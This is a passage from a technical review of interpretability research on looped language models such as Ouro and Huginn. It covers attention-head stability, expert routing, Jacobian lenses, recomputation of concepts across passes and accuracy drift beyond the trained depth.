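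The cycle does not repeat exactly either. In Huginn, probe accuracy on ARC-Easy rose considerably over roughly the first 10 passes through the same layers, then levelled off. Each virtual layer had its own probe, so accuracy could rise whether or not the direction representing the answer changed.

### Attention heads keep their roles

Blayney and colleagues' bound on how much attention can change between passes follows from a short calculation. When a head's input changes from X to X′ = X + Δ, its scores change by

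(ΔMX′ᵀ + XMΔᵀ) / √d

where M is the fixed product of the head's query and key matrices and d is the head's dimension. Each of the two terms has size at most Bκ‖Δ‖, where B limits the size of the input and κ is the size of M. The softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, at least halves the change, which gives the bound Bκ‖Δ‖/√d.

This guarantee is useful only very close to a fixed point. If we measure size as the square root of the sum of squared entries, then 100 tokens with 2,048 coordinates each, normalised so that the average squared coordinate is 1, give a B of about 453. With d = 128 and κ = 1, the bound is about 40‖Δ‖. Two attention patterns over 100 tokens can never differ by more than about 14, so the bound is informative only when the inputs change by less than 0.08 per cent per pass. A larger κ lowers this threshold. Measurements of attention are therefore more informative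 than the bound for the passes these models normally run.

Olszowiec and colleagues made such measurements in eight looped language models. They described each attention head by eight statistics, such as how much attention it gives to the first token, the previous token and recent text. They then measured how much a head's statistics changed between passes and divided that by the typical difference between two heads. A ratio of 0 means that the head behaves identically on every pass, and a ratio near 1 means that it changes between passes about as much as two different heads typically differ.

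The average ratio ranged from about 0.02 in retrofitted OLMo-2 to 0.44 in Ouro 1.4B. Heads kept their identities far better than chance in every model and on all five datasets. The one visible change in Ouro 1.4B came between passes 1 and 2, when attention to the first token rose from almost nothing to its final level in nearly all heads. Subtracting the movement shared by all heads reduced Ouro's ratio to 0.24. The remaining movement was nearly the same on every prompt, so it looks like a fixed adjustment to the pass number rather than a response to the problem.

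In the language models, a researcher who knows what a head does on one pass can expect it to do much the same on the others. Olszowiec and colleagues cite a different result for looped vision transformers, where the same heads take on different roles on different passes.

Stable heads are also indirect evidence that the features they depend on keep their directions. M always compares the same directions, so if those features moved to other directions, a head's attention pattern would usually change. But the statistics mostly describe which positions a head attends to, and a head could keep attending to the previous token while the concepts in that token's state changed direction. The eight statistics also amount to only about two independent measurements. The study covers only the last layer of each block, so it doesn't establish that heads in earlier layers are equally stable.

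### When the router chooses different experts

A looped model can perform different computations on each pass even though the passes share weights. For example, a mixture-of-experts layer replaces the MLP with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The router scores each expert with a weighted sum of the state's coordinates and runs the experts with the highest scores. The router's weights are the same on every pass, but the state changes, so the router may select different experts.

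Lee and colleagues measured this in a model that runs 8 layers twice and selects 2 of 8 experts in each layer. For each token, they compared the two experts a layer chose on pass 1 with the two it chose on pass 2. The last row of the table gives the result expected if the router picked pairs at random.

| Layer | Same two experts | No expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–6 and 8 | 4–14% | 25–53% |
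| Layer 7 | 37% | 3% |
| Random choice | 3.6% | 53.6% |

At the layers where the choice of experts changes most, the experts used on pass 1 thus barely help predict those used on pass 2. Lee and colleagues suggest that layer 7 is more consistent because it stabilises the state before the output, but they didn't test this. They also found that looped models with experts reached a lower loss than ordinary dense models for the same training compute, whereas looped models without experts did worse. They attribute the improvement to the changing choice of experts.

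Huang and colleagues tested a similar idea by intervening in a much larger model, which stores 8 billion parameters and follows Huginn's design. It runs 12 shared layers 8 times and selects 2 of 25 experts in each layer. The top-scoring expert changed between adjacent passes in 49.4 per cent of cases, compared with 96 per cent expected from random choice. The first figure probably overstates how much the computation changes, because it includes cases where the two selected experts only swap ranks.

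The intervention avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues let the router choose normally on pass 1, then forced passes 2 to 8 to use the same two experts for each token and layer. The router could still adjust how much weight each of the two received. Accuracy fell on all six tests:

| Test | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 11.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 9.6 |
| BoolQ | 8.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8.3 |
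| PIQA | 1.5 |
| COPA | 1.0 |

The model therefore depends on selecting experts again after pass 1, but it may not need different experts on every pass. Its state starts as random noise, so the selections on pass 1 may be unusually poor. Forcing later passes to keep the experts from pass 4 would test whether the model still needs to switch experts once its state has developed.

Different experts can write the same concept in different directions. One expert could write it along u on pass 1 and another along v on pass 2, without the symmetry that a block with one MLP needs to rotate its features. But the attention heads, the router and the output layers read with fixed weights, which favours experts that write in compatible directions. Neither study fitted probes across passes, so it is unknown whether switching experts changes feature directions.

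### Recording both the layer and the pass

Every probe, steering vector or sparse autoencoder for a looped model needs to be labeled with both its layer within the block and its pass. To test whether a feature changes between passes, researchers should keep the layer fixed. If a probe trained on layer 3 of pass 8 fails on layer 4 of pass 9, the cause could be the change of layer or the change of pass.

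For a re-read loop, the label should also include whether the state was taken before or after input injection, because injection changes the state between the end of one pass and the start of the next. In a mixture-of-experts loop, recording the selected experts as well would let researchers test a probe separately on tokens that kept their experts and tokens that changed them. If the probe transferred equally well to both groups, switching experts would be an unlikely cause of any change in the feature's direction.

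## What survives from one pass to the next

If a concept is readable at the same layer on passes 2 and 3, the network may have carried it across, or lost it and recomputed it. A probe can give the same result in both cases. The difference matters for steering because a pass that recomputes a concept can undo an earlier edit. Wang and Reid tried to tell the two apart by measuring how small changes in the state travel through Ouro 2.6B and Huginn. The results suggest recomputation in both models, although the evidence is much stronger for Huginn.

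### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026 to find concepts that an ordinary transformer represents without writing them down. For a source state and a later target state, the lens uses the average Jacobian over many prompts and token positions:

J = E[∂h(target)/∂h(source)]

Each entry of J is the average effect of a small change in one source coordinate on one target coordinate. To decode a state, the lens carries it forward with J and then applies the model's final normalisation N and output matrix U:

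U·N(J·h(source))

A token's lens direction is Jᵀu, where u is the token's row of U. It estimates the token's causal direction, which is the direction in which pushing the state would promote the token. Using the lens to read a state therefore assumes that the model stores a concept along the same direction that promotes it.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) works out when this assumption holds. If the source states follow a normal distribution, J equals the best linear predictor of the target from the source. Otherwise the two can differ. For example, if the source is a single coordinate h and the target is h³, the average slope and the slope of the best linear predictor are both 3 when h is normally distributed with variance 1. If h is always +1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best linear predictor has a slope of 1. In Qwen3-8B, an ordinary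 transformer, the difference shrank as the source got closer to the target, so a lens is a better reading tool over short distances.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer states are far from normally distributed. They ask instead which directions remain after averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the length of Jv is the product of the effect's average size, its consistency across later token positions, and its consistency across prompts. Suppose a push along v has an effect of size 1 on every prompt. If the effect points in one direction on half the prompts and in a perpendicular direction on the other half, the average has length 0.71. If the two directions are opposite, the average is zero. A weak result from the lens can therefore mean that the effect is small or that it differs from prompt to prompt.

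### A separate lens for each pass

To use the lens on a loop, Wang and Reid unrolled each model into its virtual layers. In Ouro 2.6B, layer l of pass t becomes virtual layer 48t + l, counting both from 0. Standard recording code attaches to a stored layer and keeps only the state from that layer's last execution, so each execution needs its own recorder. The gradients pass through the shared weights and any normalisation between passes, so the Jacobian for a single prompt is exact.

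Huginn's code also has two pitfalls that produce no error message. Some ways of specifying the number of passes stop the code from tracking gradients through the loop, which makes every Jacobian zero. The code also draws a new random starting state on every run, so Wang and Reid had to fix the random seed.

Wang and Reid first fitted a single family of lenses, all with the model's final state as their target. In Ouro, these lenses decoded passes 1 to 3 as punctuation. But with a separate target at the end of each pass, the lenses decoded meaningful concepts from pass 2 onwards. For Huginn, Wang and Reid initially placed targets after 4, 8, 12 and 16 passes, and later after every pass.

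### Italy in Ouro

One of the test prompts was "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". To complete it, a model has to work out that the country is Italy, which the prompt doesn't name. In the middle layers of Ouro's first pass, the lens produced words such as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". On pass 2 it produced "Italy", which remained readable on passes 3 and 4.

Other prompts needed fewer or more passes. When the prompt asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was already the top token at the end of pass 1. For 47 + 38, the state at the end of pass 2 decoded as "eighty", but the answer didn't settle in the middle layers until pass 4.

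Wang and Reid then tested whether the concept of Italy on pass 3 came from pass 2. They took the state in the middle of pass 2, where they had confirmed the concept was present, and multiplied it by the average Jacobian from there to the middle of pass 3. If the concept travels along a path that is roughly linear and similar for all prompts, the result should contain Italy. The table compares this path with two that don't cross a boundary between passes.

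| Path | Virtual layers crossed | Whole-state cosine | Italy recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, middle layers to the end of the same pass | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of pass 2 to middle of pass 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

The projection onto Italy fell across the boundary to about 0.1 of its value in the real pass 3 state, and it was no stronger than the projection onto control concepts. The state still kept 0.27 to 0.46 of its overall size. Distance alone is unlikely to explain the loss, because Qwen3.6-27B carried the concept over 39 layers with a lower whole-state cosine. But Qwen is a different and much larger model, the successful paths within Ouro were all shorter than the failed ones, and the comparison covers only one concept in one riddle.

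This failure means that no fixed linear path carries the concept of Italy from one pass to the next, or that the path is too weak to detect. It is not evidence that the concept rotates between passes, because if Ouro applied the same rotation Q to it on every prompt, J would include Q and would carry the concept to its new direction.

A small example shows how the reading direction can stay the same when the path is missing. The state has three coordinates: two clues, a and b, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a concept. Every pass keeps both clues and replaces the third coordinate with a·b, so a probe on that coordinate works perfectly after every pass. But the old value of the concept has no effect on the new one. The new value's derivatives with respect to a and b are b and a, which both average to zero over prompts. The average Jacobian therefore carries 82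 per cent of the state's length from one pass to the next, but none of the concept.

Probes can test the reading direction itself. At three layers of a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model, Kirin found cosines of 0.82 to 0.96 between the weights of answer-ranking probes fitted on passes 3 and 4, so at least one reading direction stays much the same across a boundary of this kind. (Between passes 1 and 4, the cosines were 0.27 to 0.55.)

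### The end of an Ouro pass

Wang and Reid attribute the loss of the concept "Italy" to Ouro's training, which requires every pass to end in a state that the output matrix can decode. They say the early layers of the next pass re-encode this state nonlinearly and in a way that depends on the prompt, so the average Jacobian can't be used to trace a concept through the re-encoding.

The states at the ends of passes look specialised for decoding. Decoding them directly gave distributions that differed from the final output by 1.7, 0.5 and 0.1 nats after passes 1, 2 and 3 (a nat is a unit of information, and 0 means identical distributions). Almost a full pass later, one layer before the end of the last pass, the difference was larger, at 0.8 nats. The prediction at that point matched the final one for 71 per cent of tokens, compared with 92 per cent at the end of pass 3.

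This supports the claim that each pass ends in a decodable state, but it doesn't explain why Italy should disappear. The next token in the riddle is a currency, not a country, so the training loss puts little direct pressure on the model either to keep Italy at the end of the pass or to erase it. In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, Sharma and Vu (2026) trained looped models with 44 and 129 million parameters, applying a loss after each of four passes. When a normalisation before the output matrix removed the state's size, the loss couldn't directly control it. In the smaller model, the average norm grew to about 39,000, compared with 44 without that normalisation. Ouro avoids this problem because, as Lu and colleagues describe, it normalises the state at the end of each pass and feeds the result into the next one. But the loss should also have little influence on any direction that barely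 affects the prediction, so Ouro could carry concepts along such directions.

Experiments on attention suggest that Ouro's passes share more than a format for tokens. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) gave Ouro short descriptions of four people, four boxes and four colours, followed by questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?" The model has to find Bob's box before it can find the colour. Accuracy rose from 58 per cent after pass 1 to 94 per cent after pass 3 in Ouro 1.4B, and from 65 to 99.5 per cent in Ouro 2.6B.

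Mu and Wang saved the attention queries that each model computed on pass 3 at the last token of the prompt. They inserted these queries into pass 1, at the same layers and heads, and left everything at earlier tokens unchanged. Among questions that the model got wrong after pass 1 and right after pass 3, this corrected 90 per cent of the smaller model's errors and 97 per cent of the larger one's. Queries from a different question corrected 24 and 21 per cent, about what guessing among four colours would give.

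Attention compares a query with a key by taking their dot product, so the transplant works only if the queries from pass 3 match the keys from pass 1. Most of these matches should fail if the features that identify boxes point in very different directions on the two passes. The result therefore suggests that Ouro keeps these features in compatible directions. However, it covers only features that attention uses for matching, and it doesn't show where the model works out which box is Bob's. The effect was also much weaker on natural questions, where the transplant corrected 34 per cent of errors in Ouro 2.6B, compared with 19 per cent when the queries came from another question, and had no clear effect in Ouro 1.4B.

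### A two-pass window in Huginn

In Huginn, concepts stay readable for much longer. For the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", each of the four original lenses ranked "Tokyo" first on the one or two passes just before its target pass. Wang and Reid number Huginn's 16 passes from 0 to 15.

| Target of the lens | Passes on which "Tokyo" ranked first |
|---|---|
| After 4 passes | 2 and 3 |
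| After 8 passes | 7 |
| After 12 passes | 10 and 11 |
| After 16 passes and the coda | 14 and 15 |

All four lenses decoded the same run of the model, so the answer was present by pass 2 or 3 and still present at the end, even though no single lens could decode it for more than about two passes. Two passes of Huginn are only 8 virtual layers, whereas the lens could decode Italy over 11 to 23 layers within one pass of Ouro.

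The lenses with targets after 8 and 12 passes are almost identical, so nearly the same reading direction for "Tokyo" works on passes 7 and 11. This rules out a slow, steady drift of that direction between these passes, but not every kind of rotation. For example, a direction that turned by 90 degrees on each pass would return to its original orientation four passes later.

The logit lens can rule out such a cycle for features close to the output, because it uses the same output matrix on every pass. From pass 3 onwards, its top token matched the next token Huginn generated at 15 to 25 per cent of positions, with no trend across passes. If the features behind these predictions turned by 90 degrees per pass, the match rate should rise and fall. But the rate is low, so features that the logit lens misses could still change direction.

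### Cutting and swapping the injected prompt

Huginn receives the encoded prompt e again on every pass, so an answer could stay readable because the state stores it or because each pass recomputes it from the prompt. Wang and Reid tested this by changing e partway through a run without editing the state.

In the first experiment, they multiplied e by a factor α from some pass onwards:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), αe)

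With α = 0.75, the model still gave its original next token on 7 or 8 of 8 prompts. With α = 0.25 or less, it did so on none of them, even when only the last four passes received the weakened prompt. Wang and Reid removed the injection completely from pass 8 on. The answer's median rank was 11 through pass 7, then fell to 2,749 on pass 8 and later to about 40,000, which is chance level.

Weakening the prompt might break the model, because training never included a missing prompt. The other experiment avoids this problem by replacing e with the encoding of a different real prompt. Wang and Reid used three pairs of prompts that differed in one word and swapped each pair in both directions, starting on different passes. In all 30 combinations, the output changed to the new prompt's answer, even when the swap began on pass 12. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one approached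 rank 1 within about four.

Wang and Reid conclude that Huginn continually recomputes its content from the injected prompt and has a memory of about two passes. This conclusion depends on both experiments, because a longer-lasting memory that new input overwrites would also produce the swap results. Injecting a prompt that suggests no answer would be a more direct test. If the old answer still faded, neither damage nor competition from a new answer would be a likely cause.

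The average Jacobians are consistent with this account. On a scale where a map that changes nothing scores 1, the map from Huginn's second prelude layer scored 0.54 to 0.77 for every target, however many passes away. For maps from states in the middle of the loop, the score fell below 0.06 within four or five passes. Over many passes, then, the encoded prompt has an effect that is consistent across prompts, while earlier loop states have almost no such effect.

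Olszowiec and colleagues found independent evidence by adding random noise to the starting state at the last token of the prompt. Noise four times as large as the state made every carry loop produce broken or unrelated text, as if the prompt had been lost. In the re-read loops, including Huginn, noise fifty times as large as the state barely changed the rates of broken, fluent or refusing answers. This fits recomputation, but it is a weaker test than the swaps because re-read loops are trained to start from random noise and the experiment didn't disturb the state later in the run.

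These findings undermine part of Wang and Reid's explanation for Ouro. Wang and Reid argue that looping itself can't be what destroys the representation of Italy, because Huginn also loops and its content survives without a decoding step between passes. But their own injection experiments show that Huginn's content doesn't survive by itself either. It is fairer to compare the two as models that both recompute their content, Huginn from a fresh copy of the prompt and Ouro from whatever information about the prompt its state still holds. It remains uncertain whether the loss on every pass plays any part in this.

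Wang and Reid call for training matched models with and without injection. The matched models in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) come close to this design. Injection helped them most on tasks that depend on details in the prompt, such as writing a program to a given specification. We would expect this if later passes draw on the prompt again, but the comparison covers task scores, not how concepts move between passes. Fitting Jacobian lenses to such models would show whether injection alone accounts for the difference between Ouro and Huginn.

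### The same map on every pass

In these Jacobians, a virtual layer's effect on Ouro's final output depends on how much computation remains and shows no sign of weight sharing. Weight sharing does show in a layer's effect on the end of its own pass. By that measure, matching Ouro layers from different passes had an average cosine of 0.885, compared with 0.716 for layers at different distances from the end. Huginn's lenses with targets after 8 and 12 passes had a cosine of 0.9991 at matching distances.

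Both views can be right at once. Suppose the state is two-dimensional and every pass rotates it by 30 degrees. The map from the start of a pass to its end is then the same for every pass, so any two of these maps have a cosine similarity of 1. The map from the start of a pass to the final output depends on how many passes remain. For two starting points three passes apart, these maps differ by a 90-degree rotation, so their cosine similarity is 0.

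In this example, the maps match perfectly even though every feature rotates, so matching maps do not show that features keep their directions. The cosine of 0.9991 means that Huginn's block has almost the same average effect on the two stretches of passes. This result concerns causal directions at a fixed distance from a target. It is evidence about reading directions only when combined with the successful decoding of "Tokyo", which shows that the concept lies where it can be read with this repeated map.

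Shared weights don't guarantee matching Jacobians, because a nonlinear block responds differently to different states. If a ReLU neuron is inactive on pass 1 and active on pass 2, a small change to its input leaves its output unchanged on pass 1 but carries through in full on pass 2. Close agreement requires either similar states or a nearly linear block. Blayney and colleagues found that each of Huginn's layers approaches its own fixed point, which would make each layer's Jacobians converge too. In Ouro, agreement was highest between passes 3 and 4, when the model's predictions had mostly stopped changing, which fits the same explanation.

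Ouro's maps are also similar across passes in the directions that matter most for the output. The 32 directions that each map amplifies most overlapped by 0.83 to 0.86 between passes, compared with 0.016 by chance. In the middle layers where concepts such as Italy appeared through the lens, the average cosine similarity between whole maps was 0.932.

According to Wang and Reid, a lens fitted on one pass can be used on the others, which would reduce the work of studying Huginn by a factor of about 16. The evidence for this is good on the later passes but weaker at the start of the loop, where states change fastest. The figure of 0.9991 also comes from two lenses whose targets are four passes apart, so a pattern that repeats every two or four passes wouldn't lower it.

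Wang and Reid also describe the repetition as running one program repeatedly, but an average over prompts can hide differences between passes. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports a counterexample from small models that repeat a two-layer block six or eight times. The models had to start at one node of a graph and name the node eight steps further on, and training rewarded only the final answer. Decoding the state after each pass showed different routes to the same target, and a single model could use different algorithms on different passes.

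### What the lenses can miss

The lens can miss a concept that is present in the state. J contains only effects on the target, so it maps anything the model stores but doesn't use to nearly zero. Wang and Reid asked the models to keep lists of words in mind and counted how many the lens could recover. The lens recovered 2.4 words in Ouro, 1.8 in Huginn and 0.7 in the far larger Qwen3.6-27B. A different way of decoding the same kind of lens roughly doubled the figures for the looped models and nearly tripled Qwen's. The counts therefore reflect the limits of the tool more than the models' memory, and failing to find a concept with the lens on some pass is weak evidence that the model has dropped it.

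The choice of data to average also matters. When Yan and colleagues kept only the 20% of token-position pairs with the largest Jacobians in ordinary Qwen3-8B, the number of places where the lens found an intermediate concept rose from 18.7 to 22.1 per prompt. A better average might also recover some of the concepts that seem not to cross a boundary in Ouro. The unaveraged Jacobian for the Italy riddle would be more informative. If it carried the concept into pass 3, the failure would come from differences between prompts. If it didn't, Ouro would probably be computing Italy again from the clues.

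Uneven spacing between lenses can make a model appear to accumulate concepts from pass to pass when it doesn't. On a prompt about the largest land animal, the four original Huginn lenses detected more related concepts on later passes, but the later states were also closer to their lenses' targets, where decoding works better. With a target after every pass, the trend disappeared. The number of detected concepts stayed between 31 and 44 per pass through most of the loop, compared with 5 at the beginning and 92 in the coda. Within each pass, the count still rose towards the target, but the resulting sawtooth pattern comes from the lenses, not from Huginn.

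Wang and Reid examined one pretrained model from each family. They repeated the analysis on Ouro 2.6B-Thinking and found nearly the same structure, but that model is a further-trained version of the same Ouro, so the comparison can't show how much the structure depends on the original training run. Ouro and Huginn also differ in injection, training loss and block size. Some of the most striking results come from a single riddle or a set of eight prompts.

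## Drift beyond the trained number of passes

A looped model can run for more passes than it did in training without any change to its weights. Designers hope the extra passes will help with hard problems, but accuracy often falls. The state may have moved into regions it never reached in training, or a feature may have turned to a new direction. Every feature may also keep its direction while something else about the state changes, such as its size, so that the output matrix and the attention heads no longer read it correctly. A newly fitted probe can help tell these cases apart, because it will find a feature that has only turned but will also fail if the model no longer computes the feature.

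### Accuracy past the trained depth

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, reports scores for models trained with four passes and run for up to eight. Its benchmarks include MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems that need long written solutions.

| Model and test | Pass 1 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 | Pass 6 | Pass 8 |
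|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | 41.21 | 67.45 | 66.64 | 65.77 | 64.49 |
| Ouro 2.6B, MMLU | 51.55 | 74.60 | 74.43 | 73.79 | 72.24 |
| Ouro 1.4B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.22 | 71.55 | 72.30 | 69.48 | 66.81 |
| Ouro 2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 18.96 | 76.44 | 71.85 | 69.19 | 39.26 |

Long answers give small errors more chances to do damage. If extra passes added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal mistake at each token, they would spoil 63 per cent of answers that are 10,000 tokens long. But neither answer length nor how much the state moves explains why the larger Thinking model loses far more than the smaller one. Both write long answers, and in the six-pass runs described earlier, most tokens settled in the larger model, whereas only about half did in the smaller one. The same paper reports that Ouro's safety keeps improving past pass 4.

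Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six passes and measured after each pass how accurately it predicted the next token of the prompt. Averaged over five datasets, the accuracy of Ouro 1.4B fell from a peak of 0.605 to 0.580 after pass 6, while that of Ouro 2.6B hardly changed (from 0.604 to 0.602). They also measured calibration by sorting predictions into 15 groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. Calibration worsened in Ouro 1.4B, where the average gap rose from a low of 0.057 to 0.087 after pass 6. On simple arithmetic, the gap rose from 0.105 after pass 5 to 0.192 after pass 6.

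Other looped models tolerate extra passes better. *UpLoop* (2026) turns an ordinary pretrained model into a looped one. A version trained with three passes scored 58.07 on average, and a fourth pass raised this to 58.55, close to the 58.70 of a model trained with four. *dLoop* (2026) loops a diffusion language model, which refines many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. It scored 78.17 on GSM8K with three extra loops, the most it had in training, and 78.39 with five.

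In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), looped models with the same design varied between training runs on binary addition. Some handled much longer numbers than those in training, while others failed on numbers just beyond the trained range. The standard deviation between runs was 0.087 to 0.122, compared with 0.005 to 0.009 for ordinary transformers.

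### Keeping an answer after computing it

Part of the decline may come from what training rewards. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small re-read loops to follow a Mealy machine, which reads one symbol at a time, moves to a new internal state and produces an output. With 32 symbols and 32 passes, the answer for symbol k first became correct on pass k.

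When training checked only the answer for the last symbol, accuracy on that symbol was 100 per cent after pass 32, 60.8 per cent after pass 33 and 22.3 per cent after pass 64. When training instead checked one randomly chosen symbol per example, accuracy on the last symbol was still 99.8 per cent after pass 64. With random choice, training may check the answer for symbol 5 on pass 32, although that answer appears on pass 5, so the model has to learn to preserve it for 27 passes.

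Varying the number of passes during training also helped. Models that always trained with four extra passes were 30.0 per cent accurate after pass 64, compared with 85.6 per cent for models that trained with zero to eight. Ouro, unlike the re-read models, always trains with the same number of passes, so its training does not reward preserving an answer after the fourth pass.

An answer can also be readable before the rest of the network can use it. Zhou and colleagues froze the state of each symbol on the pass where its answer first became correct. Every answer was correct when its state was frozen, but accuracy on the last symbol fell from 100 to 4.1 per cent, because the network had to compute later symbols from the frozen states. Freezing each state two passes later restored accuracy to 99.8 per cent. The output layer and the attention heads evidently need different things from the same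 state. The difference could be a changed direction, but it could also be information about timing that the state carries along with the answer.

### How much of the old state to keep

Blayney and colleagues also ran their small Parcae models for up to 128 passes, after training them with a random number of passes that had a mean of 8 and a maximum of 16. They trained models with ρ, the share of the old state that enters the next pass, set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and one more with Parcae's usual learned factors. They left nearly everything else in the training recipe unchanged.

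Perplexity depended on whether the state kept growing. It stayed stable far beyond pass 16 with ρ = 0.25, where the state didn't keep growing, but rose outside the trained range with ρ = 1, where it did. The mixing scores, which measure how evenly each layer spreads its attention, stayed close to their pass 16 values at ρ = 0.25 but drifted far from them at ρ = 1. Among the released models, Ouro's mixing scores similarly drift on passes well past the fourth, while those of retrofitted Llama stay constant.

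If every pass adds a vector of length 1 in the same direction, the length of the state approaches 1/(1 − ρ) when ρ < 1, which is 1.33 for ρ = 0.25 and 4 for ρ = 0.75. When ρ = 1, the length keeps growing. It is 16 after pass 16 and 128 after pass 128, which is eight times the largest length in training.

This growth could harm predictions even if no feature changed direction. Parcae's coda normalises the input to each attention or MLP step, so each step adds a vector of about the same length however large the state is. If the coda adds a vector of length 16 at right angles to the state, it turns a state of length 16 by 45 degrees but a state of length 128 by only about 7 degrees. The output layer then receives nearly the same direction as it would without the coda's correction. Blayney and colleagues didn't test this explanation or measure feature directions. The drift in mixing scores shows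 that attention changes its behaviour, which could happen because features turn or because other parts of the state grow.

### Ouro without normalisation between passes

Ouro limits the size of its state by normalising it after every pass. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) tested the model with this step skipped after every pass except the last. They kept the last normalisation because Ouro also uses it to prepare the state for the output matrix. The edit therefore changes only the state that enters the next pass and leaves the path from the final state to the prediction unchanged. With a single pass, the edited model should be identical to the original, and its results were exactly the same.

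The main task was to evaluate a Boolean circuit, a set of logical operations that feed into one another, after four solved examples. There are two possible answers, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

| Model | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 8 | Pass 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 2.6B | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.627 | 0.642 | 0.598 | 0.583 |
| Ouro 2.6B, edited | 0.530 | 0.500 | 0.058 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
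| Ouro 1.4B | 0.471 | 0.591 | 0.600 | 0.619 | 0.550 | 0.524 |
| Ouro 1.4B, edited | 0.471 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

An accuracy of zero means the model no longer gives either of the two answers. After pass 4, the edited Ouro 2.6B spread its prediction over much of the vocabulary, with an entropy of 12.1 bits compared with 0.95 in the original (an even spread would be about 15 bits). By pass 32, its prediction was more concentrated again, but on a token that wasn't a possible answer.

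The norm of the state never exceeded 2.021 times its value after pass 1, so the state had not exploded. Viakhirev and colleagues fitted a new linear probe to the edited model's states after pass 4 to test whether the answer could still be read from them. The probe's accuracy was 0.556, hardly better than the 0.519 of a probe trained on shuffled labels. In the original model, the probe reached 0.674, against 0.555 with shuffled labels.

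If the edit had only rotated the answer to another direction, the new probe should have found it. More likely, the shared layers received states they were not trained on and stopped computing the answer. But the probe's margin was small even in the original model, because Ouro is not very good at this task, so the probe could easily miss a weakened answer.

Skipping the normalisation can also change the state's direction, even if the norm stays nearly constant. Ouro's normalisation rescales the whole vector and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Gains of 2 and 0.5, for instance, turn the vector (1, 1) by 31 degrees. Without the normalisation, the next pass therefore receives a state with differently scaled axes. The experiment shows how badly the shared layers handle such a change when researchers impose it, but not whether the unedited Ouro changes its feature directions from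 pass to pass. Removing only the rescaling or only the gain would show which of the two the layers depend on.

Accuracy fell abruptly when Viakhirev and colleagues normalised less often. With normalisation after every second pass, Ouro 2.6B still tended to answer in the right format after pass 4, but its accuracy was 0.496, no better than chance. In an eight-pass run with normalisation only after passes 4 and 8, accuracy was zero.

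### Retraining the head and the last layer

If the damage came only from a mismatch between the output head and the new states, retraining the head should repair it. Viakhirev and colleagues tested this on models with 19 million parameters, trained from scratch with four passes and normalisation between them. Removing the normalisation between passes lowered accuracy on the circuit task from 0.998 to 0.639 after pass 4. They then froze the shared block and retrained the output matrix and the normalisation before it for 300 steps. This raised accuracy to 0.756, recovering a third of the lost accuracy, and retraining for 3,000 steps recovered hardly any more. Part of this gain may come from the extra training itself, because retraining also improved accuracy after a single pass, where removing the normalisation between passes has no effect.

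Retraining the last of the six shared layers along with the head raised accuracy to 0.940 after 300 steps and 0.996 after 3,000, which recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. On a second task, which involved following pointers through a list, retraining the head alone again recovered about a third of the lost accuracy, and retraining the last layer as well recovered 98 per cent within 30 steps.

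Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that the damage is in the last layer and the head. The result shows that the first five layers can work without the normalisation if the last layer adapts to its absence. But the last layer runs on every pass, so it also produces the state that the first layer takes as input on the next pass. Retraining it could therefore repair the loop itself, for example by making it produce states that resemble the normalised ones. Retraining a separate copy of the last layer that runs only on the final pass would show whether the fault is in how the final state is read out or in the loop itself.

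A new head is linear, so it could compensate for any fixed rotation of the feature directions in the final state. It recovered at most a third of the lost performance, so most of the damage was something other than such a rotation.

### The readout blind spot

Sharma and Vu propose a different reason for loops to go wrong, which they call the readout blind spot. If a model normalises its state H before the output matrix, doubling H leaves the prediction the same. The loss L therefore satisfies L(αH) = L(H) for every positive α, and differentiating with respect to α at α = 1 gives

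∇L(H) · H = 0

The loss after a pass thus provides no direct signal about the size of the state on that pass. Losses after later passes can provide an indirect signal, but it weakens as the state grows.

Now suppose that the model doesn't normalise the state between passes, only the input to each layer. Write the state as su, with size s and direction u. For large s, a pass adds an update b that depends almost entirely on u. If a is the part of b along u and b⊥ is the part at right angles to it, then approximately

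new size = s + a, and new direction = u + b⊥/s

If a stays positive, the state grows on every pass, and the larger it gets, the less each pass can turn it.

This accounts for the growing norms that Sharma and Vu found in their 44- and 129-million-parameter models, despite a loss after every pass. At the larger size, the average norm after pass 4 reached 56,051, and a penalty on the size of the state reduced it to 22. In one of the smaller models, each later pass added about 258 to the state's root-mean-square size but moved it only about 15 perpendicular to its current direction. At that rate, the pass after the tenth turns the whole state by about a third of a degree, and passes 10 to 30 together turn it by at most about 4 degrees. Growth in scale would therefore tend to stabilize the state's direction, although a feature that makes up little of the state could turn further without much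 effect on the overall direction.

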